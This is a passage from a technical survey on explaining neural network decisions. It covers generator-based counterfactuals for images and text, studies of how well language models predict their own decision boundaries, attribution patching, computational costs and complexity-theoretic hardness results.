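3. Inside this patch and the patches from earlier rounds, shift Z so as to make a smile more probable while keeping the image close to the original. Everywhere else, reset Z to its starting value.
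4. Predict a clean image from Z and paste only the current patch into the original photograph.
5. Stop when the classifier gives "smile" a probability of at least 0.85. Otherwise return to step 2, for at most 15 rounds.

The full method, which uses repeated rounds and patches, flipped 99.9% of predictions on one set of faces, while a version with a single round and no patches flipped 41.6%. More than 99% of the successful counterfactuals took ten rounds or fewer.

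### What the images cost

The generator takes far longer to train than to use. The table gives training times and the time to produce one counterfactual. Geiger and colleagues used a single NVIDIA L40S for all their work, and Zeng and colleagues trained their generator on four AMD MI250X GPUs.

| Generator and images | Training | One counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, small photographs of faces | 20.4 hours on four GPUs | 0.4 seconds |
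| Geiger and colleagues, diffusion, chest X-rays | 40.6 hours | 0.09 seconds |
| Geiger and colleagues, diffusion, brain scans | 12.5 hours | 0.72 seconds |
| Geiger and colleagues, autoencoder, chest X-rays | 1.1 hours | 0.06 seconds |
| Geiger and colleagues, autoencoder, brain scans | 28 minutes | 2.15 seconds |

The figure of 0.4 seconds comes from a run of 1,000 faces that took 6.37 minutes, about a third of the time MaskDiME needed. But MaskDiME can use an already trained generator, while the faster method needs 82 GPU-hours of training. Since it saves 13 minutes per thousand faces, a user with similar hardware would have to explain several hundred thousand faces to make up for that training. For ordinary photographs of faces, MaskDiME may therefore take less computing time overall. A hospital with unusual images may have to train its own generator, which requires a large collection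 of those images. Jeanneret and colleagues note that this is a serious obstacle where data are sensitive, although the images need no labels.

Memory requirements have also limited who can use these methods. On an NVIDIA V100 with 32 GB, MaskDiME used about a tenth of the peak memory of the competing methods ACE and RCSB, and ran over 30 times faster than DiME.

An attribution map takes less computation than any of these counterfactuals. In Zeng and colleagues' method, for example, every round begins by computing the kind of gradient map that SmoothGrad users would inspect directly. A counterfactual that takes ten rounds therefore requires ten such maps, plus the generator's computation.

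The extra work doesn't always produce a better explanation. Geiger and colleagues compared two maps of what influenced the same classifier: the plain difference between the scan and its counterfactual, and Integrated Gradients. They measured how much of each map fell outside the region annotators had marked as diseased.

| Map | Swallowing pressure | Chest X-rays | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|
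| Difference from diffusion counterfactual | 91% | 97% | 90% |
| Difference from autoencoder counterfactual | 87% | 97% | 89% |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zeros | 85% | 92% | 65% |
| Integrated Gradients, diffusion counterfactual as baseline | 75% | 85% | 60% |
| Integrated Gradients, autoencoder counterfactual as baseline | 72% | 88% | 61% |

Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros needs no generator, yet its maps were more focused than either difference map on all three kinds of image. On another measure, the autoencoder's difference map did slightly better than every alternative for swallowing pressure. Maps do better in this comparison when they agree with what doctors marked, but a classifier may rely on something doctors did not mark. The comparison also reduces each counterfactual to a map of changed pixels, and a person may learn more from seeing the original and counterfactual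 images side by side.

An expert must inspect the counterfactual images one at a time, and the times above don't include this. Weng and colleagues point out that a counterfactual for a heart diagnosis may alter the region around a pacemaker without making clear whether the pacemaker or the tissue mattered. Saliency maps have the same problem, so they need the same inspection.

### Separating the generator from the network

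The main objection to generated counterfactuals is that they reflect patterns the generator has learned as well as the network's behaviour. In the loan example, the refused applicant has an income of 4 and savings of 1, and needs only savings of 3 to be approved. The average applicant has an income of 6 and savings of 3. A generator that tends to produce typical applicants may therefore return exactly those figures, which the network will approve. The explanation then includes a rise in income, which the generator added because people with more savings usually earn more, even though income has no effect on the score.

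Experiments with images show that the generator itself has a considerable influence. When Jeanneret and colleagues added noise to faces and let the diffusion model remove it without guidance from the classifier, 8.6% of the predictions flipped. The generator's settings matter too. Zeng and colleagues varied the amount of noise while explaining the same smile classifier, and used another network to count how many facial attributes had changed.

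| Share of noise | Predictions flipped | Attributes changed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 87.3% | 3.16 |
| 0.4 | 99.9% | 1.22 |
| 0.6 | 99.9% | 1.78 |
| 0.8 | 99.9% | 2.20 |

Someone who saw only the counterfactuals might conclude that the classifier relied on more features in some rows than in others, although the classifier was the same in all of them.

It is tempting to solve this by preferring the generator that changes the fewest attributes, as many researchers do. Jeanneret and colleagues explain why this can go wrong. If a classifier really does rely on several correlated features, a good counterfactual should show all of them, and a method that alters only the mouth will hide the problem while getting a better score. They propose a different measure. For each attribute a, it compares the correlation c between smiling and a in the labels of the dataset with the correlation c′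 between the changes that the counterfactuals make to smiling and to a:

correlation difference = Σₐ |cₐ − c′ₐ|

A low correlation difference means that the counterfactuals change attributes together about as much as those attributes occur together in the data. DiME scored only slightly better than an earlier method, DiVE, on this measure (2.30 against 2.36), though it changed clearly fewer attributes (3.72 against 4.63). On the same task, Zeng and colleagues' method changed fewer attributes than DiME (1.71) but had a worse correlation difference (2.59).

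Neither measure establishes whether the counterfactuals are faithful. The correlations in the formula come from the dataset's labels, not the classifier. If smiling people in the photographs tend to have high cheekbones, a generator that always draws the two together will get a good score, even if the classifier being explained uses only the mouth.

Furman and colleagues' method for tabular data is an extreme case. Its generator trains on a dataset that the classifier has labelled, learning to produce, for each example, something like the nearest examples with the other label. It then generates counterfactuals quickly, in one forward pass, without running the classifier. Two classifiers that agree on the whole dataset would therefore get the same explanations, as they would with conditional Shapley values, so the method is associational in the terms used here, despite its name. The classifier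 is run again only if someone checks whether the generated example flips its prediction.

A generator can also fail to reproduce features the network uses. DiME redraws pendants and hands inaccurately, so its counterfactuals would poorly explain a classifier that relied on them. A generator may not produce a usable counterfactual for difficult images. According to figures that Guo and colleagues take from earlier work, DiME flipped none of the predictions when turning one kind of animal into another, such as a sorrel horse into a zebra. Their own method flipped at least 99.7%, but they warn that noisy gradients can still misplace its mask.

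Restricting the changes to a small region makes an explanation easier to read but can hide some of what the classifier relies on. In Zeng and colleagues' method, the finished image differs from the original in only one connected patch, so it could not show that a classifier relies on a blurred background or on two marks in opposite corners. The explanation looks simple partly because the method limits the changes to one patch.

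Finally, a generator that draws only plausible images will hide weaknesses that appear only on implausible ones. If a faint pattern, invisible to people, makes a classifier detect a smile, a good generator will draw an actual smile and never reveal the pattern. In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) deliberately suppress such patterns by using a second model, trained to withstand adversarial changes, to keep the diffusion process from settling on trivial alterations. The images look more realistic, but they depend on the generator and the second model as well as the classifier. Whether the hidden weaknesses matter depends on the inputs the classifier will receive, as it did in the dispute over Shapley values. A company worried about attackers needs to know about such patterns, while a doctor asking about one ordinary X-ray may not.

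### Checks and planted features

If a counterfactual changes several things, we can check whether each change was needed by undoing them one at a time and rerunning the network. In the loan example, putting income back to 4 leaves the score at 3, so the change in income was unnecessary. With images, we can paste back parts of the original, although this may create visible seams.

Repeating the procedure with different random noise also helps. The classifier stays the same, so a change that appears in only one run out of five is partly due to chance. Jeanneret and colleagues consider variety between runs an advantage, because a classifier may have several weaknesses. Guo and colleagues reply that much of DiME's variety comes from changes to irrelevant background. On a standard measure of visual difference, DiME's runs differed by 0.21 on average and MaskDiME's by 0.04.

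Geiger and colleagues filter more systematically by using the counterfactual as a baseline for Integrated Gradients. If the generator changes a pixel that has no effect on the classifier, the gradient for that pixel is zero and so is its attribution. This explains much of the gap between the difference maps and the last two rows of the table above. The filter is especially important for their diffusion generator, which works from the label "healthy" and doesn't use the classifier. Its difference map would be the same for any classifier, and only the gradients make the result specific to the one being explained. The filter cannot restore anything that the generator failed to change.

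Guo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the correct counterfactual for a real photograph. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a feature themselves. Geiger and colleagues inserted a tumour-shaped object into half of a set of healthy brain scans and trained a classifier to find it, so the original scan was the exact counterfactual. When they moved the baseline for Integrated Gradients from this scan towards their generated versions and then to a blank image, the attributions became steadily worse. The quality of the generator therefore directly affects the explanation. On real chest X-rays, where the generators did worst, the counterfactuals were only somewhat closer to the healthy images than the diseased images were. The distance from the set of healthy X-rays was 414 for diseased images, 388 for the autoencoder's counterfactuals and 348 for the diffusion model's, while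 two halves of the healthy set were only 21 apart.

Older tests planted a spurious correlation in the training data. Researchers trained a classifier on faces in which every man smiled and no woman did, then checked whether counterfactuals for smiling also changed the person's apparent sex. Jeanneret and colleagues object that correlations in real data are partial and involve many features at once, so success in such an extreme case may not generalize. If the generator was trained on the same faces, it might also change both features because they occurred together in its training data, and the test would then reveal nothing about the classifier.

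Weng and colleagues designed a test with weaker correlations. They made three training sets, in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the positive cases also had a suspected shortcut, and trained a classifier on each. For faces, the label was age and the shortcut was a smile. For medical images, the shortcuts were pacemakers, chest drains and ruler markings in photographs of skin lesions. A generator then added or removed the shortcut in a balanced set of test images, and the researchers measured how much each classifier's confidence changed. If the change is larger for classifiers trained on the more biased sets, the method is detecting reliance on the shortcut.

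Adebayo and colleagues used the same kind of test to decide which of their networks were flawed, but their cues, such as a hospital tag, were easier to add to an image than a pacemaker. Here a separate classifier, trained to recognise the shortcut, guides the generator, so the edited images do not depend on the network under test. The classifier trained on balanced data acts as a control, because its confidence should also change if the generator damages the surrounding lung while erasing a pacemaker, provided the classifier is sensitive to that damage.

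The editing itself now works well. Zeng and colleagues report that their pacemaker edits achieved the intended classification in every case and altered the rest of the X-ray less than earlier methods did. These results measure how well the tool erases pacemakers. A hospital would still have to suspect that pacemakers affect its diagnostic network, then run that network on the edited images. Ordinary counterfactuals could in principle reveal a cue that nobody suspected, but only if the generator can draw it and an expert notices it.

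### Editing text with a language model

For text, a language model can serve as the generator, because it can rewrite a sentence and keep it grammatical. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, used a procedure with three stages. Applied to the sentiment of a film review, it goes as follows:

1. Give the review to the model under study and record its label, for example "positive".
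2. Instruct a language model to edit the review as little as possible so that the label becomes "negative".
3. Give the edited review to the model under study and see whether its label has actually changed.

In the experiments, the same model did all three tasks, but the procedure also works with a separate editor. Neither version requires training a generator, and each explanation takes only a few calls to a language model.

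The objection about habits also applies to text. Suppose we want to know whether gender influences a model that screens job applications, and we have an editor rewrite a woman's cover letter as a man's. The editor may change "she" to "he" and also turn the captain of a netball team into the captain of a football team. If the screening model's score rises, the sport could be the reason. Keeping netball would isolate the effect of the pronoun, while changing it might be closer to a structural counterfactual, in which gender affects the sports people play. But then the result depends on the editor's assumptions about men and women. The editor's instructions therefore need to specify what stays fixed, and someone has to check a sample of the edits.

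Some kinds of text are harder to edit than others. Kalyvas and colleagues found that changing a few emotional words is often enough to change a film review's sentiment. Their second task was to judge how one sentence relates to another, such as whether "A man is outdoors" follows from "A man is playing guitar in a park". Changing that relation usually means altering the people, actions or places in a sentence, which changes the meaning more.

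### Counterfactuals that models write about their own answers

When a language model edits a text to change its own answer, the edit implies a prediction that the model will answer the new text differently. The user can accept this prediction on trust, as the model's explanation of itself, or test it by running the model on the edited text, which makes the edit an intervention with a measurable result.

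Kalyvas and colleagues did this with ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, ranging from about 1 billion to over 70 billion parameters. The larger models changed their own answers far more often. The share of answers that flipped rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in size (a correlation of 0.87). The larger models also directed more of their edits at words that human annotators had marked as evidence for the original label (a correlation of 0.78). Size correlated much less with how close the edited text stayed to the original.

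The text edits showed a trade-off similar to the one with images. When the model had to name the words behind its answer before editing them, its edits were smaller and agreed better with the human annotations, but they flipped the answer less often. A reader who judged by appearance would have preferred the less faithful explanations. Classifying and editing in one conversation produced the highest share of flips in 12 of 20 combinations of model and task.

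These results don't establish that large models can identify why they gave an answer. Any good writer can turn a positive review into a negative one by changing the emotional words, without knowing anything about the classifier. Comparing the model's edits with those of another model of similar ability would help to show whether its success reflects more than editing skill. It is also hard to tell whether an edit is the smallest that would have worked, because there are too many possible edits to try.

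Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided that problem by using small tables of data written out as sentences. In one task, a model judged from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. There were only 1,920 combinations, so the researchers could obtain the model's answer for every one and find the nearest input with a different answer. Two other tasks concerned house prices and heart disease. For a model's suggested counterfactual, they calculated

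excess distance = distance to the suggestion − distance to the nearest input that flips the answer

on a scale where 1 is the distance between the two most different inputs in the table. They tested seven models, first asking simply for a counterfactual and then, separately, for the smallest one. The results for OpenAI's o3 show the general pattern. The excess distances cover only suggestions that flipped the answer.

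| Result for o3 | Any counterfactual | Smallest counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions that flipped the answer | 100% | about 40% |
| Excess distance, income | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Excess distance, house prices | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Excess distance, heart disease | 0.50 | 0.02 |

When o3 wasn't told to keep the change small, it often made a very large one. To turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, it chose the largest possible house in 46% of cases, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. This predictably flipped the answer. When o3 was told to keep the change small, its changes were usually too small to flip the answer. Across all seven models, the instruction reduced the share of suggestions that worked on the income task from 97% to 36%. The models found a nearest counterfactual in 3% of cases without the instruction and 15% with it, and no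 model exceeded 32% on any task.

Mayne and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. Twenty different wordings of each request gave much the same result for Llama 3.3 70B, as did three other measures of distance. Its answers were also stable, since 91.4% of the suggestions that had failed still failed under all 50 phrasings of the income question. They also report that models can calculate the distance reliably. The most likely remaining explanation is that the models predict their own answers poorly.

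The two studies seem to disagree about the effect of model size, because Mayne and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's general ability and its performance. But their models were all fairly capable, while Kalyvas and colleagues included very small ones. The difference in tasks probably matters too. Replacing "terrible" with "great" is a small but decisive edit, so a model can succeed without being able to predict where its answer changes. With ages and blood pressures, it has to predict roughly where the threshold lies. Both studies used models well behind the best of late 2026, and the rates may have improved since.

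Suppose a model classifies a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 as at high risk of heart disease, but would classify him as low risk at 120 or below. If the model generates the explanation that a pressure of 110 would have changed the classification to low risk, the explanation is true but exaggerates the change required. Running the model again at 110 would not reveal the exaggeration, which would take further runs at values between 110 and 135. If the explanation is instead that lowering the pressure to 130 is the smallest change that would have been enough, it is false, and one run at 130 would show this.

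*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a less strict standard, under which an explanation is faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's answers to related inputs. The test compares the observer's accuracy with and without the explanation, and the paper concludes that models' explanations of themselves improve it. This result is compatible with the failures Mayne and colleagues found. An observer who is told "110 would have meant a low risk" can correctly predict the answer at 105, even though the statement doesn't help them predict the answer at 125.

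## Computing costs of the three kinds of method

Counting passes through the network is a way to compare how much computation methods need, regardless of hardware. A forward pass computes the output from an input. A backward pass computes the gradients of that output, which takes one to two times as much arithmetic as the forward pass.

| Method | Passes for one explanation |
|---|---|
| Probe, already trained | None beyond the forward pass the network makes anyway |
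| Gradient, or gradient times input | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated Gradients | 20 to 300 forward, and as many backward |
| Occlusion of 196 image patches | 197 forward |
| LIME with 1,000 altered copies | 1,000 forward |
| Exact Shapley values of n features, one baseline | 2ⁿ forward |
| Patching one component | 3 forward: two ordinary runs and the patched one |
| Nearest counterfactual, search of 1,000 steps | 1,000 forward, 1,000 backward |
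| Structural counterfactual for a given change | 1 forward, once a causal model has supplied the altered features |

Methods higher on the ladder of causation do not always need more computation than lower ones. Answering a single "what if" question about a network takes about one forward pass, whether the question is interventional or counterfactual. Finding a nearest counterfactual takes much more computation because the search involves answering thousands of such questions. Structural counterfactuals need little computation, but somebody has to work out the causal equations first.

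A graphics processor can handle all 197 occluded images in one batch, but the steps of a counterfactual search have to run one after another because each starts from the result of the previous step. Searches also often have to be repeated. Trying ten starting points with each of five settings of the weight on the desired output would turn 1,000 steps into 50,000.

Exact Shapley values become impractical as the number of features grows. Ten features require 1,024 forward passes, 20 require about a million, and 30 require about a billion, which would take 12 days at a millisecond each. Averaging over several baselines multiplies these figures by the number of baselines. Most software therefore estimates the values by sampling. Adding 30 features one at a time in a random order takes about 30 passes and measures each feature's contribution once, so 100 orders take about 3,000 passes. The sampling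 error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many orders.

### Attribution patching

Activation patching requires a separate run for each component, so testing one takes little compute but testing all of them takes a lot. A language model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads has 1,024 heads, so testing each one takes 1,024 patched runs per pair of prompts, plus two ordinary runs. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates all 1,024 effects from two forward passes and one backward pass.

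Take the earlier example, in which activations from "The Louvre is in" replace those in a run on "The Colosseum is in". Let m be the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". The estimate for a head is

effect ≈ (a_source − a_base) · ∂m/∂a

where a_source is the head's activation on the Louvre prompt, a_base is its activation on the Colosseum prompt, and the gradient comes from the Colosseum run. One backward pass gives the gradients for every head at once. The total arithmetic is that of three or four forward passes, compared with 1,026 for exact patching, so the shortcut is roughly 250 to 350 times cheaper.

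The estimate is exact if m changes linearly as the activation moves from one value to the other, but it can be badly wrong otherwise. For example, if m follows the saturated function from the discussion of gradients, patching a from 2 to 0 lowers m by 1, but the estimate is zero because the gradient at 2 is zero.

The shortcut works quite well for small parts of a model. Nanda found that it agreed well with exact patching for the outputs of single heads, but poorly for the running total that passes from layer to layer, where a patch changes much more at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy reported later in 2023 that the shortcut recovered known circuits better on average than a search that patches connections one at a time. These circuits were mostly in small models, and researchers had originally found them by patching.

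In a 2024 paper on AtP*, an improved version of attribution patching, János Kramár and colleagues identified two main reasons why the original method misses important components. First, when an attention head already puts nearly all its weight on one token, its attention is saturated and the gradient is close to zero. Second, when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, a small error in either can hide a real effect. AtP* recomputes the attention weights exactly and repeats the backward pass with some paths blocked, which takes more compute than attribution patching but far less than exact patching. Averaging the gradient over several points between the two activations, as Integrated Gradients does, also helps with saturation.

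A sensible compromise is to estimate all 1,024 effects, then patch the 50 largest exactly. This rules out heads whose effects were overestimated but cannot find those whose effects the estimate missed, so it is worth running another 50 or 100 passes on heads picked at random from the rest.

### Easy and hard problems

Pass counts describe particular algorithms, and a better algorithm might need fewer passes. Complexity theorists study how fast any algorithm for a problem could be. They call a problem easy if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. For example, if the time grows with the square of the input size, doubling the input quadruples the time. Time that grows as 2ⁿ, where n is the number of features, is not polynomial, and going from 30 features to 60 multiplies it by about a billion.

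P is the class of yes-or-no problems that are easy in this sense. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" is easy to check, given the evidence. For example, "Can this application be approved by changing at most five entries?" is in NP, because anyone given the changes can check them by running the network once. An NP-complete problem is one of the hardest in NP, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every other problem in the class. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as these, but need not be yes-or-no questions.

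Counting all the solutions to a problem can be harder than finding one. The class #P contains counting problems, such as counting the ways to change at most five entries in an application that would get it approved. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in #P.

### Why nearest counterfactuals can be hard to find

The nearest counterfactual is easy to find for a perceptron, a single unit that compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold. Suppose a lender adds 3 points for a job, 2 for owning a home and 2 for a guarantor, subtracts 4 for existing debt, and requires 5 points. An applicant with a job and a debt scores −1, which is 6 short. Clearing the debt would add 4 points, and a home or a guarantor would add 2. Taking the largest gains first gives the smallest number of changes. Here the applicant needs two, clearing the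 debt and either finding a guarantor or buying a home.

This shortcut fails for networks with a hidden layer, because the effect of one change can depend on all the others. Artelt and colleagues collected the known results, most of which concern binary inputs.

| Classifier | Nearest counterfactual | Plausible nearest counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Decision tree | Polynomial time | Not known |
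| ReLU network | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Several perceptrons combined | NP-complete | Not known |

The difficulty arises because a neural network can encode 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle that is NP-complete. The puzzle consists of many conditions, such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to choose true or false for each letter so that every condition holds. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if this condition fails and 0 if it holds. A network that sums the outputs of one such unit per condition counts the failures, so finding an input that brings its output to 0 solves the puzzle.

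The plausibility column is for the worst case, in which a second ReLU network classifies inputs as realistic or not. The puzzle can then be built into that second network, so even the perceptron becomes hard to explain. A simpler test might not have this effect. For instance, if each entry only has to stay within its own limits, the perceptron's problem remains easy because the search can skip the forbidden changes.

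Related problems can be harder. For ReLU networks, it is NP-hard to find a counterfactual that remains valid when the model changes. Finding the smallest set of input entries that guarantees the decision, whatever values the other entries take, is also NP-hard. This problem probably belongs to a harder class than NP, because even checking a proposed set requires considering every combination of the other entries' values. For classifiers whose output never falls when an input rises, finding one counterfactual is easy, but listing them all is not.

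Finding a counterfactual that is nearly the best can be as hard as finding the best one. Artelt and colleagues prove this for a version of Wachter's formula that puts a weight μ on the distance instead of on the squared error in the output. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer and binary inputs, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within a factor of 2^p(n) of the minimum, where n is the number of nodes and p is any polynomial. They prove the same for ensembles of decision trees and for nearest-neighbor classifiers.

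To see why, let the desired output y′ of the puzzle network be 0. If the puzzle has a solution, the minimum is at most μ times the largest possible distance, which is tiny when μ is tiny. If it has no solution, at least one condition fails and the minimum is at least 1. With μ small enough, even an answer within an enormous factor of the minimum would reveal which case holds, so an algorithm guaranteed to come within that factor would solve the puzzle.

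This argument depends on the difficulty of finding any input with the desired output, near or far. A lender usually has approved applicants on file, and each is a counterfactual of sorts for a refused applicant. The relevant question is then how much closer to the refused applicant a counterfactual could be. A 2018 result, which Artelt and colleagues cite, is about distance alone. For ReLU networks with n neurons, it rules out a polynomial-time algorithm guaranteed to approximate the minimum distance to within a factor much better than ln n, or about 7 for 1,000 neurons.

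### Shapley values and circuits

Shapley values are hard to compute for a different reason: they involve counting. Suppose a network outputs 1 if an input meets all of a logic puzzle's conditions and 0 otherwise, and each entry of the input is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. The average output is then the share of all possible inputs that solve the puzzle. The Shapley values for an input add up to its output minus this average, so a fast way to compute them would also give a fast way to count the solutions. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues proved in 2021 that, with independent features, computing Shapley values is in general exactly as hard as computing the average output, and that computing Shapley values is #P-hard even for logistic regression.

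A perceptron's nearest counterfactual is easy to find, but computing the exact Shapley values of its yes-or-no decision is #P-hard, even with a single baseline of zeros. Deng and Papadimitriou proved an equivalent result in 1994 about voters with unequal numbers of votes. If the weights are small whole numbers, an algorithm can count the combinations efficiently by tracking only the running total. Shapley values are also easy to compute for the perceptron's score rather than its decision, because each one is the feature's weight times the difference between the feature's value and its baseline value.

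The number of combinations also limits circuit searches. Testing all 523,776 pairs among 1,024 heads takes a lot of computation but is possible, whereas the 2¹⁰²⁴ possible subsets are far too many to test. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham showed in 2024 that many natural versions of the problem, including finding the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour, are intractable for ordinary layered networks, and that several are hard even to approximate.

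They also found weaker goals that are easy to reach, such as finding a circuit that works and has at least one component it cannot work without. If the 1,024 heads are removed one by one, in any order, and the behaviour is present at the start and absent at the end, it must disappear at some step. Repeatedly testing the midpoint of the remaining range finds such a step in ten tests, and the heads left just before that step form the circuit. The search needs so few tests partly because its guarantee is weak, and the circuit may still contain hundreds of useless heads.

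### An unproved assumption

All of these hardness results assume that P ≠ NP, or something closely related. If P and NP were equal, every NP-complete problem would have a polynomial-time algorithm. As of late November 2026, nobody had proved that they differ. On 24 November, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that he had just raised his confidence in P ≠ NP from 95% to 96%, because Anthropic and OpenAI had proved an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP. Four days later, Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, still treated the question as open.

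Aaronson had earlier lowered his figure from 97% because the two companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT takes exponential time. "NP-complete" therefore does not mean "takes 2ⁿ steps". Running times can fall between polynomial and exponential, and some of these problems are lower in that range than most experts had believed.

The larger uncertainty for explanations is whether real cases are as hard as the worst ones. A proof of hardness shows that every fast algorithm fails on some networks and inputs, but those may be networks that encode logic puzzles, which a network trained on loan records is unlikely to do. Artelt and colleagues call for research on average cases and note that general results for continuous features such as income are largely missing.

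They also point out that nobody has analysed counterfactuals that use a causal model. Finding the least costly action with such a model seems to be at least as hard in general as finding a nearest counterfactual, because the two problems are the same when no feature in the model affects another.

### Measured times on tables of data

Counterfactual searches are often very fast in practice. *Robust to Which Model Change* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) timed counterfactual methods on four tabular datasets of medical, wine and credit data. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 32 units, and ran on a laptop. Each method received 3,093 requests. The last column gives the average share of altered networks (retrained ones, for example) for which a counterfactual still worked, as a range over the four datasets.

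| Method | Mean time (seconds) | Median time (seconds) | Still works after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest example with the desired label | 0.0037 | 0.0042 | 82–95% |
| Wachter's search | 0.0058 | 0.0036 | 52–68% |
| BetaRCE | 0.020 | 0.016 | 97–99% |
| RobX, balanced setting | 0.040 | 0.030 | over 99% |
| RNCE | 0.262 | 0.0007 | 98–99% |
| APΔS | 3.9 | 2.6 | 59–96% |

On average, APΔS took almost 700 times as long as Wachter's search, and 43 of its requests reached the 30-second limit without an answer. It tests each candidate counterfactual on 1,378 copies of the network with slightly altered parameters. Its guarantee covers only such small changes, so its counterfactuals often failed when the network was retrained from a new starting point.

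The table leaves out preparation that some of the fast methods require. BetaRCE, for example, needs 32 additional networks. RNCE prepares a set of candidates during its first request for each network, which is why its mean time is much higher than its median.

Wachter's search is fast because it doesn't guarantee the smallest change. On the diabetes data, where both methods always found a counterfactual that worked on the original network, the average distance was 0.447 for Wachter's search and 0.276 for APΔS. Wachter's search therefore missed closer counterfactuals that APΔS found, even though APΔS had to meet a stricter requirement. The theorems about yes-or-no inputs don't apply directly to this benchmark, because its features are numbers, but the result is what one would expect from a heuristic on a hard problem.

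### Measured times on recommendations

Size matters much more for systems that recommend films or products. For these systems, an explanation is a set of past interactions, such as purchases or ratings, whose removal or alteration would change the recommendation. In *From Top-1 to Top-K*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) used two NVIDIA T4 graphics processors to measure the time per explanation on the Amazon (about 7,000 interactions), Yahoo (366,000) and MovieLens (575,000) datasets. The first three methods in the table use only one user's history, while the others can alter the whole network of users and items.

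| Method | Amazon (seconds) | MovieLens (seconds) | Yahoo (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.016 | 0.026 | 0.028 |
| SHAP | 0.111 | 0.732 | 1.254 |
| LXR, trained in advance | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| UNR-Explainer, tree search | 0.8 | 29 | 213 |
| CF², gradient search | 4 | 163 | 946 |
| CLEAR, trained in advance | 0.002 | Out of memory | Out of memory |

These figures are for explaining one item in a list of five. Explaining the whole list with CF² took 1,688 seconds (28 minutes) on Yahoo. The long searches also did not always find small changes. On MovieLens, CF² altered about 66,000 interactions on average to explain one item, too many for a user to learn much from, and it removed the item from the list only 54% of the time.

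Nguyen and colleagues say SHAP is slow because computing Shapley values takes exponential time. The average MovieLens user has 95 interactions, which would give about 4 × 10²⁸ sets to evaluate. A method that finishes in less than a second must sample the sets, group the interactions or use some other shortcut, so these times are for an approximation.

### Training once for many explanations

LXR and CLEAR show another way to reduce the cost per explanation. A search forgets everything it learned when it moves to the next case. One can instead train a second network on many cases to produce the explanation directly, after which each new case takes a single pass through that network. The training pays for itself after

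N = training time / (search time per case − trained network's time per case)

cases. Furman and colleagues report that their generator for tabular data took 0.12 seconds to produce counterfactuals for 100 people, while three competing methods each averaged over 1,000 seconds, or more than 10 seconds per person. They do not report the training time. If it were an hour, the generator would pay for itself after at most 360 people. But against a search that takes 0.0058 seconds, as Wachter's did in Kostrzewa and Zięba's benchmark, it would take nearly 800,000. The networks and computers were different, so this is only a rough comparison, but it shows how strongly a claimed speed-up depends on the method chosen for comparison.

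Li, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning*, observed the crossover on 13 time-series datasets, including heart recordings and sensor readings. Their method compresses each series with an autoencoder and trains a network to alter the compressed form so that the decompressed series gets a different label. In each of 50,000 training steps, the network generates a counterfactual and learns from whether the classifier's label changed, so training requires the classifier's outputs but not its gradients.

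On small test sets, such as one with 28 recordings, the ordinary searches finished sooner because training took up most of the new method's time. On the largest test sets, with 1,320 to 2,850 series, the new method was the fastest overall, including training. It changed the label in about 95% of cases on average. Its counterfactuals looked more like real data than those of the searches, but they were farther from the originals by most measures, partly because decompression spreads a change over the whole series.

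The same approach can speed up attribution. In *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained one network to mark the important parts of a series and another to alter them. For data from a boiler, Integrated Gradients took 123.6 units of time and the trained network took 0.9. For counterfactuals on an artificial dataset, two searches took 39 and 6,628 units, and the trained network took 0.075. The tables do not name the unit. If it is seconds, the reported training time of 3 to 15 minutes equals 5 to 23 runs of the faster search on a test set of that size, and is shorter than one run of the slower search. More runs may be needed before training saves time, because training for counterfactuals takes longer when there are more classes.

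The trained network was faster but somewhat less reliable. On heart recordings, it achieved the requested label 85% of the time, while the 39-unit search, called AB-CF, always did. Checking a counterfactual takes one forward pass, so a user can keep the network's successful answers and run a search only for the rest, which would avoid 85% of the searches at that success rate.

A trained explainer also becomes outdated when the network it explains changes. A lender that updates its network every month may have to retrain the explainer each time, and would then need to reach the break-even number of explanations within the month. This is much harder for photographs, where training a generator can take tens of hours, than for tables.

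### Legal duties to explain decisions

These results are relevant to what the law can reasonably require. Artelt and colleagues mention the European Union's AI Act, which gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to an explanation. Article 86 of the Act requires "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. It does not require the smallest change that would have reversed the decision, and nobody knows how to guarantee finding that change in every case for a large network.

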